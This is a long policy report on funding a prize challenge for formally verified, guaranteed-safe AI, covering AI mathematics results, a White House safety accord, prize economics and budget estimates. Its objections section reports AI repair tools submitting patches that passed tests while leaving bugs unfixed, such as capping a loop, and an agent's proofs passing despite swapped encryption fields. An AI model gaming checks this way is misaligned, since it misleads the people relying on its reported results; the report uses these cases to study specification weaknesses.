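It is too early to base a budget on the start-ups' own forecasts. &Truth estimates that AI makes formal verification at least 100 times faster and that its methods make it another 100 times faster. Together those gains would cut the 27 person-years of work on seL4 to about five hours. The company published no benchmark results to support either estimate.

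Two completed projects are better evidence. In one, Axiom's AI agents translated a proof into about 43.1 million lines of code that a computer can check. A Russian science report, *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики* (Самойлова, 2026), calls the theorem the longest in the history of mathematics. Length alone may therefore no longer prevent a machine-checked proof, at least when mathematicians have already written the argument down.

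The other project is closer to guaranteed-safe AI. Kim reports that Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, proved chosen security properties at 239 entry points (places where outside code can call a library) across 123 open-source libraries. The proofs assume a simplified model of the Linux operating system and cover only programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor. Even ordinary software therefore needed a world model, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything outside that model.

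The growth of these companies could also raise a sponsor's costs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians are leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups including Harmonic and Axiom. A sponsor would have to hire the challenge's judges and specification writers from the same small group.

### What the large companies spend on a proof

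In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten mathematical problems. It said nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. It also published versions of the proofs in Lean. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of each solution at under $2,000, based on the token prices of one of its public models. Shortly before, Anthropic had spent $100,000 on tokens to search for weaknesses in cryptography.

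Willison points out that OpenAI did not report how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it tried 100 problems to solve ten, the cost per solution would be up to ten times as high. The $2,000 figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of training the model. It is still useful to a sponsor because it suggests that one attempt at a hard proof can cost less than a judge's flight and hotel. Most of the expense would come from making many attempts and paying the people who decide what to prove.

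### Mathematical tests without prize money

AI companies have repeatedly entered difficult mathematical tests that paid them nothing. At the 2025 IMO, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. XTX's $5 million prize was open at the time, but its terms required entrants to share their models publicly, and neither company did.

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), each reported a perfect score of 42 on the problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched that, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had a fixed time to answer. Xiaohongshu said that the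 rules banned human help during the test and that it sent its solutions to the IMO organisers for grading.

Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, then gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that all four got full marks. His private test is weaker evidence than an officially graded entry, but it suggests that the IMO can no longer distinguish between the best models.

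First Proof, a test organised by a group of mathematicians, is harder and closer to research. Its first round, in February 2026, gave AI systems a week to solve ten problems whose answers the organisers had not yet published. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and judged at least five of the proofs likely to be correct in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It had at first thought the same of its proof of the second problem, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI staff had suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked it to clarify some proofs and picked the best of several attempts at some problems.

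For the second round, later in 2026, the organisers set stricter rules and accepted only publicly available models. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that OpenAI was the only company to enter, alongside three academic groups. OpenAI's model solved four or five of the ten problems. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven by using the same OpenAI model as its core and querying other companies' models when that model failed to make progress.

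The stricter rules produced better evidence but reduced the number of entrants. A guaranteed-safe AI challenge would face the same tradeoff, since requiring entrants to use public models could exclude the companies with the strongest ones. It could still allow private models for finding the proof, because the judges can check a certificate without knowing which model found it. But they would need the controller's neural network, which a company might be reluctant to hand over.

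Money for the second round of First Proof came from philanthropic foundations and from unrestricted donations by major AI companies, including Anthropic, which did not enter. Some of it paid expert graders, who met at Harvard for two days to read the proofs. Some systems cost almost $1,000 to run on one problem and still got it wrong.

### What the White House accord requires

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and reports that the White House is considering whether to make them binding.

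In December the administration set a deadline of 31 December for the companies to hire external auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Reuters gives 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum standards on internal controls.

The reported terms do not require a formal guarantee, a machine-checked proof or a numerical limit on the probability of harm, and they do not commit any money to research. An audit of the grid controller could establish that the company had tested it, recorded the failures and had an independent team review the results. The company could pass that audit without anyone knowing whether the yearly chance of a blackout was one in ten thousand or one in ten.

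Critics doubt that the audits will be strict. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the independent assessments and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain from tighter rules, but her question is fair. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, whereas at ARIA the sponsor hires the red team.

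The January standards could still create some demand for proofs. If they let a company offer a machine-checked proof as evidence that a control works, an auditor could rerun the checker instead of relying on the company's own tests. The first candidates would be narrow controls, such as permits for AI agents, which are one of ARIA's suggested targets.

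## Why teams enter and sponsors pay

The AI Cyber Challenge produced enough data to estimate whether entering made financial sense for teams. A sponsor's decision to fund a challenge depends more on what it wants besides a winning entry.

### When a team should enter

On financial grounds, a team should enter a contest when

pV + A + S > C

where:

- V is the prize, and p is the team's chance of winning it. With several prizes, pV is the sum of each prize multiplied by the chance of winning it.
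- A is advance funding, which the team keeps even if it loses.
- S is the value of side benefits, such as reputation, products and hiring.
- C is the cost of competing, including any paid work or research that the members give up.

At the start of the AI Cyber Challenge's final year, an average finalist had just won $2 million at the semifinal. According to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025), the teams received this money to continue their work into the final, so it counts as advance funding. Prizes in the final totaled $8.5 million. If all seven finalists had equal chances, each team's expected prize, pV, was one seventh of that, about $1.21 million, and its expected total was $3.21 million.

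*Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025) reports that about 15 members of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug worked full-time on its system for the final. At an assumed $200,000 per person per year for pay, benefits and overheads, they would cost $3 million. An average finalist with a team of that size would gain about $0.2 million, before any side benefits. It would gain $1.7 million if each person cost $100,000, which may be more realistic for graduate students, and lose $1.3 million at $300,000, a plausible figure for senior company engineers. These estimates are based on one team's size and leave out the few programmers that 42-b3yond-6ug hired from industry.

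Four of the seven finalists came from universities, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*. University labour is cheaper on paper, but lkmidas writes that the team largely abandoned coursework and research projects to compete, and C should include those losses too.

The contest looked much less attractive at the beginning. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts 42 entrants before the semifinal, so an average entrant had a one in six chance of reaching the final. If it planned to spend $3 million in the final for an expected gain of $0.2 million, that chance was worth about $36,000, enough to employ one engineer for two months. Prize money alone could hardly have justified a serious first-year effort at these costs.

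DARPA gave some entrants more help through seven small-business awards, which Trail of Bits (2024) confirms were worth $1 million each. At the assumed rate, each award would pay five engineers for a year. The other entrants presumably had cheap labour, were optimistic about winning, or expected side benefits.

The winners did receive side benefits. Team Atlanta gave $2 million, half of its first prize, to its laboratory at Georgia Tech for research, scholarships and the cost of running its system on open-source projects. OpenAI then added a donation and model credits. According to CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, all three winning teams planned to put most of their prize money into further research or to look for ways to sell the technology.

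A sponsor can change which teams enter by moving money between the advance and the final prize. In the table, the total for seven finalists stays at $22.5 million, each team's cost stays at $3 million, and the final's money is treated as a single prize. The figures are estimates of a team's expected gain or loss before side benefits.

| Advance to each finalist | 5% chance of winning | 14% chance (one in seven) | 33% chance |
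|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | –$1.9 million | +$0.2 million | +$4.5 million |
| $2 million, as in the AI Cyber Challenge | –$0.6 million | +$0.2 million | +$1.8 million |
| $3.2 million, the entire sum | +$0.2 million | +$0.2 million | +$0.2 million |

An average team expects the same amount however the sponsor splits the money between advances and prizes, but a larger advance greatly reduces its risk. In the real final, there were three prizes for seven teams, so an average team had a four in seven chance of winning no prize. It would then have lost $1 million, or $3 million if DARPA had paid no advance. A university laboratory or small company might survive the smaller loss but not the larger one. Paying everything in advance would remove the risk, but also any financial reward for doing better than the other teams.

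A proof contest may also end without a winner. DARPA ranked its finalists, so each prize was certain to go to someone. In the invented grid challenge, the $10 million goes only to a team that proves the blackout bound. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that anyone succeeds and the four contracted teams are equally good. Each then has a 7.5 per cent chance of winning, worth $750,000. To match the average finalist's expected $1.21 million from DARPA's final, the sponsor would need a purse of about $16 million. It could instead add the difference to each team's contract, which would cost less than $2 million in total.

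### Why entrants spend more than the purse

Prize organisers often count on teams to spend more than they can win. The best-documented case is the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for cars that could travel the equivalent of more than 100 miles on a gallon of fuel and that a manufacturer could produce commercially. For *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) interviewed the teams and organisers, watched the main events and surveyed the entrants during the contest, then compared what they saw with economists' theories of how prizes work.

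In all, 111 teams entered 136 vehicles. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), together they spent far more than the $10 million purse, mostly their own money or that of friends and family. The teams would have exceeded the purse by spending an average of just over $90,000 each, so the total is weak evidence of what a typical team spent. More surprisingly, three teams each spent more than they could have won.

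Many entrants told Murray's team that they wanted publicity, new markets or fun, all of which belong in S, and that winning was not a significant motive. Winners of space prizes also seem to have wanted other rewards. *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay 2011) reports that Scaled Composites spent about $30 million to win the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, and that Masten Space Systems spent about $2.5 million to win $1.15 million in a contest for lunar landers. Kay advises sponsors to set a purse that covers only part of the expected cost and to choose a goal with commercial prospects.

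Overconfidence is another possible explanation. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) cites earlier research on laboratory contests in which every player pays and only the best get a prize. Players in these contests often spend far more in total than the prize is worth, even though they have no product to sell or reputation to build. A sponsor gets the extra effort whatever the cause, but teams that misjudged their chances may not enter a second contest.

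Diamandis, who founded the X Prize and advocates for prizes, claims that a well-designed prize leads teams to spend 10 to 40 times the purse. The AI Cyber Challenge probably came nowhere near that. If the seven finalists had 15 people each, at $200,000 a person, they would have spent $21 million in the last year, slightly less than the $22.5 million they won over the two rounds. The true total was higher, because this estimate leaves out the first year and the eliminated teams, and some finalists were larger. Shellphish had 25 people at the semifinal, according to Arizona State University's *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition*. Even so, spending ten times the $29.5 million purse would have taken nearly 1,500 person-years at the same rate.

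Heavy spending also does not prove that a prize caused an invention. Rethink Priorities, a research group that reviewed the subject for philanthropists, found little quantitative evidence of how prizes affect innovation. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes, acknowledges that systematic evidence on whether the same inventions would have appeared anyway is still emerging. The UK Government's *Evidence Review* of 16 environmental prizes is more positive and gives benefits of about 8 to 16 times the cost for grand prizes, but it cautions readers about the methods behind such long-term estimates.

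### How rivals change the effort

The number of entrants is easier to study, because some online platforms run thousands of similar contests. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 of them on TopCoder, where skilled programmers compete in virtual rooms to solve algorithm problems. Several rooms received the same problem. Most had 15 to 20 people, and sizes varied partly because some who signed up never appeared. The researchers could therefore compare rooms of different sizes while controlling for skill.

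Each extra rival lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, or 1.6 per cent, but barely changed the best score in the room. Having more rivals discouraged everyone a little, while also raising the chance that one person would find an unusually good solution.

Each extra rival lowered the best score by about 5.5 points when a problem belonged to one field and had a standard method of solution, but raised it by about two points when the problem combined several fields.

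Skill also mattered in 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes, where Boudreau and colleagues found that most contestants did worse as rivals were added, while the most skilled did better. They suggest that an average contestant facing many equals has less reason to try, while a very strong one expects most newcomers to be weaker and works slightly harder to stay ahead of them. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* (2017) makes a similar theoretical case, correcting an earlier model in which every contestant tried less hard as the field grew.

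### Whether this holds for proof work

The grid challenge combines power engineering, probability, machine learning and formal proof, so the TopCoder evidence suggests it should benefit from having many entrants. But the shortage of experts makes them harder to attract. Even the Rust Foundation's open contest drew few outside contributors, and each grid team would need several experts.

If four strong teams each have an independent 10 per cent chance of proving the bound, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. With eight equally strong teams, it would be 57 per cent. But if the sponsor paid for eight teams and the same experts spread themselves across them, reducing each team's chance to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one success would still be about 34 per cent.

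A small pool may also discourage the best people. The strongest TopCoder contestants could assume that one more rival would probably be mediocre, but in formal verification, a new entrant able to submit a serious proof is likely to be another expert. A proof team could also risk millions of dollars, while a TopCoder contestant risks only the time spent on one session.

AI may ease the shortage by letting less specialised teams search for proofs, but teams that use the same models may also fail in the same places. Zhang and colleagues report that about 94 per cent of teams' spending on language models in the AI Cyber Challenge final went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The systems around those models still varied widely, from conventional testing tools with some AI help to designs in which AI agents did most of the reasoning. A sponsor that wants independent attempts should therefore choose teams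 with different methods rather than rely on the number of entries.

The research supports funding a few strong teams in advance and letting outsiders enter cheaply, but gives little support to a large winner-takes-all contest with no advance funding. Graff Zivin found that winner-takes-all rewards did not reduce innovators' average output and raised it for those working in teams. That finding covers people who had already joined a contest, so it does not establish that a proof team could afford to enter one.

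### What each sponsor would want

A defence agency would gain evidence that a difficult technique works. Kathleen Fisher, then an office director at DARPA, said in *AIxCC* (2025), the agency's podcast about the contest, that entrants had at first expected conventional program analysis to win but had changed their minds about AI. A proved grid controller could likewise change the minds of engineers who doubt that anyone can guarantee a neural network's behaviour.

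DARPA would need a possible military use and would probably require open release, as it did in the AI Cyber Challenge. It also pays for use after the contest. It is distributing the extra $1.4 million announced at the final in steps of $10,000, up to $200,000 for each finalist, as teams apply their systems to critical software. The need for secrecy could deter the agency, because a realistic public model of a national grid would help an attacker look for weak points. DARPA might therefore insist on an invented grid, which would make the result less convincing to real operators.

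An agency responsible for one sector could share the cost. ARPA-H joined the AI Cyber Challenge because hospitals take unusually long to fix software flaws. A US health official quoted by CyberScoop said a fix takes 491 days on average in health care, compared with 60 to 90 in most industries. An energy ministry might have a similar reason to join a contest on power grids.

A national research funder such as ARIA would look for benefits to its own country, including cheaper energy, new companies and a lead in a young field. It already requires its teams to publish specifications and proofs, and would probably ask the same of entrants. ARIA cancelled its largest planned award, so it would probably worry more about being tied to a fixed goal than about the cost. Any long contest is likely to change. The organisers of the automotive prize had to split the field into two divisions and add two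 races after the contest began, and Murray told MIT News that such changes are almost inevitable. ARIA would therefore have good reason to want published review dates and a rule for compensating teams if it changed the goal.

Philanthropists can pay for work that has no military use and doesn't obviously benefit one country over others. A prize lets them avoid paying for failure and may attract other people's money. They would probably demand open release, as XTX does for its olympiad prize and its mathematics grants. The weak evidence on what prizes achieve could deter them, because a careful donor would ask whether the same $10 million in grants would do more. The cost of running a prize could also deter them. Murray says that governments know grants are expensive to administer but "think that prizes come for free".

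AI companies have the most to sell. A guarantee that outsiders can check might open markets, such as power and transport, where buyers will not rely on test scores. A contest also publicizes their models and introduces the companies to possible recruits. The known price of these benefits has been low. CyberScoop lists Microsoft as a fourth donor of $350,000 in credits to the AI Cyber Challenge. In return, a company might want entrants to use its models, or it might want early access to the results or the right to keep its own entry private.

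Companies also have reasons to stay away. A company could lose in public to a rival's model. If the contest succeeded, regulators might expect a proof from everyone, including the sponsor. And a company that wants verified software can pay its own staff to write it, without sharing anything.

### Objections to a prize for safety guarantees

Prizes reward what organisers can specify, and much of AI safety is hard to specify. *A Theory of Grand Innovation Prizes*, by Galasso, Virag and Mitchell, starts from the premise that nobody can list in advance every technical feature a new invention should have. The AI Cyber Challenge illustrates the gap between what organisers can specify and what they want. Zhang and colleagues took two ordinary AI repair tools and collected the patches that compiled, removed the known crash and passed the tests. Experts found that 38 per cent of one tool's collected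 patches and 46 per cent of the other's were wrong. Some stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions without correcting its cause. Another prevented a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours.

Even with a machine-checked proof, a careless specification could let through a controller that satisfies the written rule and still causes what engineers would call a blackout. DARPA's scoring suggests a partial remedy. In the final, the organisers tested each team's patches against the crashes that all the teams had found, not just its own. A grid sponsor could likewise pay rivals and the red team for any scenario in which a controller fails this way.

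That would improve the specification for a chosen problem but would not correct the choice of problem. Sponsors will find it much easier to offer a prize for a safe grid than for a chatbot that never manipulates its users. Grants for research on specifications are a better way to fund work on manipulation by chatbots until somebody can state what a winning entry would have to prove.

Specialist teams worry instead that a frontier laboratory will win with a general model. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, the inputs that triggered each of the final's 63 planted flaws. Using a model from early 2025, it correctly patched 33 of them over three attempts, at a total model cost of about $120. The study's accuracy figures imply that Team Atlanta's winning system submitted about 31 correct patches in the final. The comparison favors Claude Code because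 it did not have to find the flaws or run unattended for six days. But models have improved a great deal since then, and a specialist who expects to lose to the next release will set p close to zero and not enter.

If a laboratory won, the sponsor would still get a controller and a certificate that anyone could check. The prize would be a poor use of money only if the laboratory would have done the work anyway. A sponsor can reduce that risk by spending more of the budget on world models and specifications, which a general model cannot settle without engineers, and by reserving a smaller prize for entries built on open models. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate track of this kind because the AI Cyber Challenge gave teams little reason to invest in open models. Two teams trained their own versions, and only one used them in the final.

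Companies that donate could also influence the rules. A donor might press for a specification that suits its product, or for a test that needs more computing than its rivals can afford. The risk is greatest when organisers revise the rules midway. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the final rulings on duplicate submissions and accuracy came after the last practice round, and lkmidas describes building two new components very close to the deadline to deal with them. There is no sign that a company had asked for those rulings, but a similar change would look suspicious in a contest where a sponsor was also competing.

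Donated credits seem to be less of a problem than control over the specification. Google gave the finalists as much as Anthropic and OpenAI did, yet the finalists spent only about 6 per cent of their total on its models in the scored round. The organisers could settle the specification before accepting company money, keep donors off the judging panel and have independent experts approve any later change in public.

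Better verification tools may also make AI more capable, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A proof checker can mark millions of attempts without human help, which makes it a convenient source of rewards for training models in mathematics and programming. Tools that look for flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others could adapt the contest's systems to write exploits, or use its records of real flaws before maintainers fix them. They argue that the defensive benefit is greater because the systems also write repairs, and the organisers report flaws privately, with a standard 90-day limit before publication.

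One reply to the worry that a challenge would speed up AI's general abilities is that it would add little to what investors already fund. Harmonic, Axiom and &Truth alone have raised about $429 million, and the whole hypothetical grid challenge would cost about 7 per cent of that. But a sum that small would also do little to speed up general proof tools, which weakens the case for the challenge. The sponsor would do better to leave proof search to the companies and pay for grid models, blackout specifications and certificates for particular controllers. It could publish all of these while holding back any training data or search methods that would mainly make models stronger.

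## A budget and timeline for a guaranteed-safe AI challenge

The amount sponsors pay for a year of one team's work varies more than tenfold. The table compares the main efforts and adds the closest precedent for the grid challenge, the Grid Optimization Competition. ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's research agency, funded the competition from 2015 to 2024 to find software that runs a power network more cheaply without overloading it. The competition's figures come from *Supporting ARPA-E Power Grid Optimization* (2024), the final report by PNNL, the government laboratory that organised the contest.

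| Effort | Commitment | Payout | Duration | Cost per team-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million in prizes, later $30.9 million | About $29.5 million | 2 years | $1.6 million in prizes per finalist |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | $55–60 million for the whole programme | About $9 million in prizes | 3 years | $0.4 million in prizes per finalist |
| ARIA cybersecurity call | £20 million | Not published | 10–15 months | £2.0–4.2 million ($2.5–5.3 million) |
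| CLARA | Total not published | Not published | 2 years | At most $1.0 million |
| AI for Math Fund, first round | $18 million | Not published | 1–2 years per grant | $0.3–0.6 million |
| Grid Optimization Competition | Up to $5 million for teams, plus prizes | $9.24 million in prizes | Nearly 9 years | At most $0.3 million in advance funding |
| High Assurance Cyber Military Systems | $81.3 million | Not published by team | 4 budget years | Number of teams unknown |
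| AIMO Prize | $10 million | At most about $1.3 million | 3 years so far | Not meaningful with over 1,000 teams |

The last column is an estimate. ARIA's lowest blue-team award, £2.5 million over 15 months, works out to £2.0 million a year, and its highest, £3.5 million over 10 months, to £4.2 million a year. The dollar figures use an exchange rate of $1.27 to the pound.

CLARA's cap of $2 million over two years allows at most $1 million a year. According to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), teams must pay for computing out of the $2 million, which also includes up to $60,000 in hackathon payments.

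The AI Cyber Challenge figure is $22.5 million divided among seven finalists over two years. ARPA-E's $5 million, divided among 18 funded teams, comes to about $280,000 each for the year before the first final. The AI for Math Fund figure assumes that first-round grants lasted as long as second-round grants.

Prize money per team-year understates the cost of the work. The $3 million a year estimated earlier for a 15-person finalist team is almost twice the average prize income. ARIA's rate is the better guide for production-quality verified software, and CLARA's is the better guide for a research prototype.

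Reuters' *Geeks Win Millions for Teaching Computers to Battle Each Other* reports that DARPA spent $55 million on the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA's budget books list $60.4 million, but that includes $6.6 million planned for the year after the final. Without that money, the total is about $54 million, close to Reuters' figure.

### Three versions and what they would cost

A challenge budget has seven parts:

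Total = specifications and test systems + team funding + computing + red team + judging and administration + prize purse + deployment support

The estimates below cover three possible challenges:

- **Verified components.** The sponsor publishes specifications for eight pieces of security software, such as login code or a permit system for AI agents. Eight teams receive small advances, and each proved component wins $300,000.
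- **Funded teams under attack.** Six teams build verified software for two years while a red team attacks their work.
- **Grid controller.** Five teams spend three years building a neural network controller and trying to prove the one in ten thousand bound on blackouts.

| Cost, in $ million | Verified components | Funded teams under attack | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications and test systems | 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 | 18 × 0.15 = 2.7 | 15 + 10 + 5 = 30.0 |
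| Team funding | 8 × 0.25 = 2.0 | 12 team-years × 1.6 = 19.2 | 15 team-years × 2.4 = 36.0 |
| Computing | 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 | 12 team-years × 1.4 = 16.8 | 15 team-years × 1.4 = 21.0 |
| Red team | 16 attacks × 0.09 = 1.4 | 2 years × 2.5 = 5.0 | 3 years × 2.5 = 7.5 |
| Judging and administration | 3 staff × 2 years × 0.2 = 1.2 | 5 staff × 3 years × 0.2 = 3.0 | 7 staff × 5 years × 0.2, + 1.2 = 8.2 |
| Prize purse | 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
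| Deployment support | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 10.0 |
| **Total** | **11.0** | **52.7** | **122.7** |

The budget of $150,000 for each software specification is a guess. It would pay for nine months of expert time at $200,000 a year, split between writing the specification and looking for gaps in it. For comparison, *SpecAgent* (2026) cites a project in which people spent five months specifying and verifying one parser for security certificates.

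The grid model has a partial precedent. RealEstateRama's *DOE Announces $11 Million for Seven New Projects* (2015), a reprint of a government press release, describes ARPA-E's funding for realistic, open models of electricity networks. The budget raises that $11 million to $15 million to account for inflation. The $10 million for checking the model against operators' records and the $5 million for the specification are guesses.

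The $250,000 advance for each component team is close to ARPA-E's average. Each funded team would get about $3.0 million a year, based on the middle of ARIA's range spread over 15 months, and $1.4 million of that would go to computing. Grid teams would also need power engineers, so their staff budget is 50 per cent higher, which is another guess.

The computing budget has good precedents, but their costs vary widely. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Anthropic's coding agent to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. The work cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud machines.

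Under those subscriptions, the agents read 174.3 billion tokens, nearly all of them repeated text that the provider had stored, and wrote 235 million. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Mythos Preview, and assuming that repeated text costs a tenth of the normal rate, this use would cost about $520,000. ARIA's computing allowance for the same 102 days would be about $460,000. A sponsor should keep an allowance of that size, since it cannot count on every team getting this much use from a flat-rate subscription.

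*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) gives a higher estimate for seL4, the operating system core that ARIA uses as its benchmark. Proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals at $12.60 each would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million.

**Red team, judging and administration.** The red-team figures follow ARIA's rates. The staff numbers are guesses, but the grid contest shows what the staff would do. PNNL (2020) reports that its researchers and their partners wrote the problem, checked the data, designed the scoring and evaluated 26 teams. The extra $1.2 million in the grid column would pay for 30 million processor hours, about as many as all the rounds of that contest used, at an assumed four cents each.

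**Prizes and deployment.** The component prize is based on the entry condition. A team would receive $250,000 in cash and $150,000 in computing, and an even chance of winning $300,000 would be worth another $150,000. The total, $550,000, falls within the $450,000 to $640,000 that ARIA pays a blue team per cycle. The other two purses are judgment calls, with the $10 million figure taken from the earlier grid example. The budget for deploying components is based on DARPA's limit of $200,000 per finalist, and the two larger deployment budgets are guesses.

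### Which inputs matter most

The component prize would cost about $10 million. The cost depends mainly on the number of targets, since each adds about $1.2 million. Five would cost about $7 million and twelve about $16 million.

The funded programme would cost between $30 million and $60 million for any number of teams from three to seven. The total depends most on the cost of a team-year. At CLARA's $1.0 million, it would fall to about $29 million, which might be enough for six prototypes but probably not for six products. At the top of ARIA's range, it would rise to about $80 million.

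The grid challenge would cost more than $100 million by this estimate. A sponsor could cut that to about $90 million by funding only three teams and dropping the trial with a grid operator. The world model is the most uncertain cost. If it cost as much as DARPA's $77 million programme on attacks against power networks, the total would be about $170 million.

The $30 million announced in the earlier grid example would pay for only the world model and specification in this budget. ARPA-E's contest also supports a high figure, because its network data, team advances and prizes came to as much as $25 million, excluding the organisers' own costs, even though it required neither proofs nor a red team.

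### From announcement to final

The schedule counts months from the public announcement.

| Stage | Verified components | Funded teams under attack | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications and test systems ready | 4 | 4, for the first targets | 18 |
| Teams start | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| First full review | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| Final | 14 | 28 | 54 |
| Deployment support ends | 24 | 36 | 60 |

ARIA planned for 15 weeks between opening its call and starting the first projects, so four months is a realistic wait before software teams start. Component teams would then work for ten months, the short end of ARIA's range. The funded teams would have two years, like those in CLARA and the AI Cyber Challenge, and the grid teams three years, like those in the Cyber Grand Challenge. If the challenge were announced in January 2027, the finals would be in March 2028 for the component teams, May 2029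 for the funded teams and July 2031 for the grid teams.

The grid schedule is ambitious because it allows only 18 months for preparation. The organisers of ARPA-E's contest started work 38 months before registration opened and 50 months before the first final. The shorter schedule assumes that organisers can reuse the open network data and that AI will speed up the modelling.

Each year of delay before the teams start would cost $1.4 million in organisers' salaries, plus whatever the modellers need. After they start, a year's delay would cost about $23 million, because the sponsor would also be paying five teams and a red team, whether they were working or waiting. The sponsor should therefore sign the main team contracts only after the model has passed its tests.

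The organisers also need time to evaluate entries after the final. ARPA-E's first final closed on 31 October 2019, and the results came out on 12 February 2020. Programs written in MATLAB ran so slowly in parallel that they delayed the evaluation, and the organisers banned the language from later rounds. In an early trial without time limits, some entries ran for more than 90 hours.

Machine-checked proofs should be faster to judge. Building and checking the whole xv6 proof takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. The rules should still cap checking time, because an entrant could submit a valid proof that takes weeks to check.

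### Why the model may take longer than the proof

xv6 is a far easier system to model than a power grid. Its processor has an official mathematical description, and an engineer can test any doubtful point in minutes. Even so, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests comparing their model with three reference systems and found 35 discrepancies.

Many were harmless, but the researchers had modeled the disk as handling requests in the order it received them. The reference system sometimes changed the order, so they had to revise the model and part of the proof. They also found an error in the official processor description. Under that description, one processor could restore access to a page of memory just after another had removed that access.

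Grid modellers will have to wait longer for evidence. They can compare a model's behaviour in a cold snap with records of past cold snaps, but no such records exist for a network with new batteries and a new AI controller. For that network they must rely on experiments, expert judgement or the next cold winter, and faster proof search would not shorten the wait.

ARPA-E's organisers needed several attempts to write down even a conventional grid problem. They published the formulation for the first challenge in August 2018 and had revised it five times by April 2019. The last version, which had 82 pages and 211 equations, appeared six days before the first trial event closed. For the second challenge, they repeatedly replaced faulty practice data over three months.

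Specifications have a similar problem. AI can now draft them very cheaply, but someone must still decide whether they describe what users want. *SpecAgent* reports an average cost of about $0.62 per program for its specification and verification work.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports an error that proofs missed in security software written by AI agents. An agent swapped two fields while deriving encryption keys, and every proof passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields. Testing the software with OpenSSH, an independent and widely used program for secure connections, exposed the error. The two computers completed their opening exchange, but the first encrypted packet failed.

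Organisers can automate part of this checking. Lahiri describes a method that takes a correct output, alters it and tests whether the specification rejects the altered version. In one set of specifications, automated checks found three that people had mislabelled and two that were self-contradictory. Grid organisers could add different kinds of blackout to simulated records and check that the specification counts each one.

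Contestants can also help check the specifications and code. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 multi-module software projects and let AI agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the supplied code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. A sponsor could pay a small reward for each such proof before the main contest opens. Experts would still have to read the specifications, because this method would not find one that is consistent but describes the wrong thing.

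The theorem about what xv6 displays on its console depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, not counting the model of the processor. At an assumed 50 lines an hour, an expert would need about 93 hours to read them carefully once. The expert could skip most of the 1.27 million lines that the agents wrote, because a machine checks the proofs.

### How quickly a fixed target goes out of date

The field has already moved past the 2025 benchmark that ARIA cited in its call, on which off-the-shelf models did about three times as well in Dafny as in Lean. In an easier task from the same study, models had to restore missing proof hints in Dafny programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 89 per cent of these, and all the models together about 96 per cent. With scores that high, a prize for that task would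 have been almost useless as a test of new methods.

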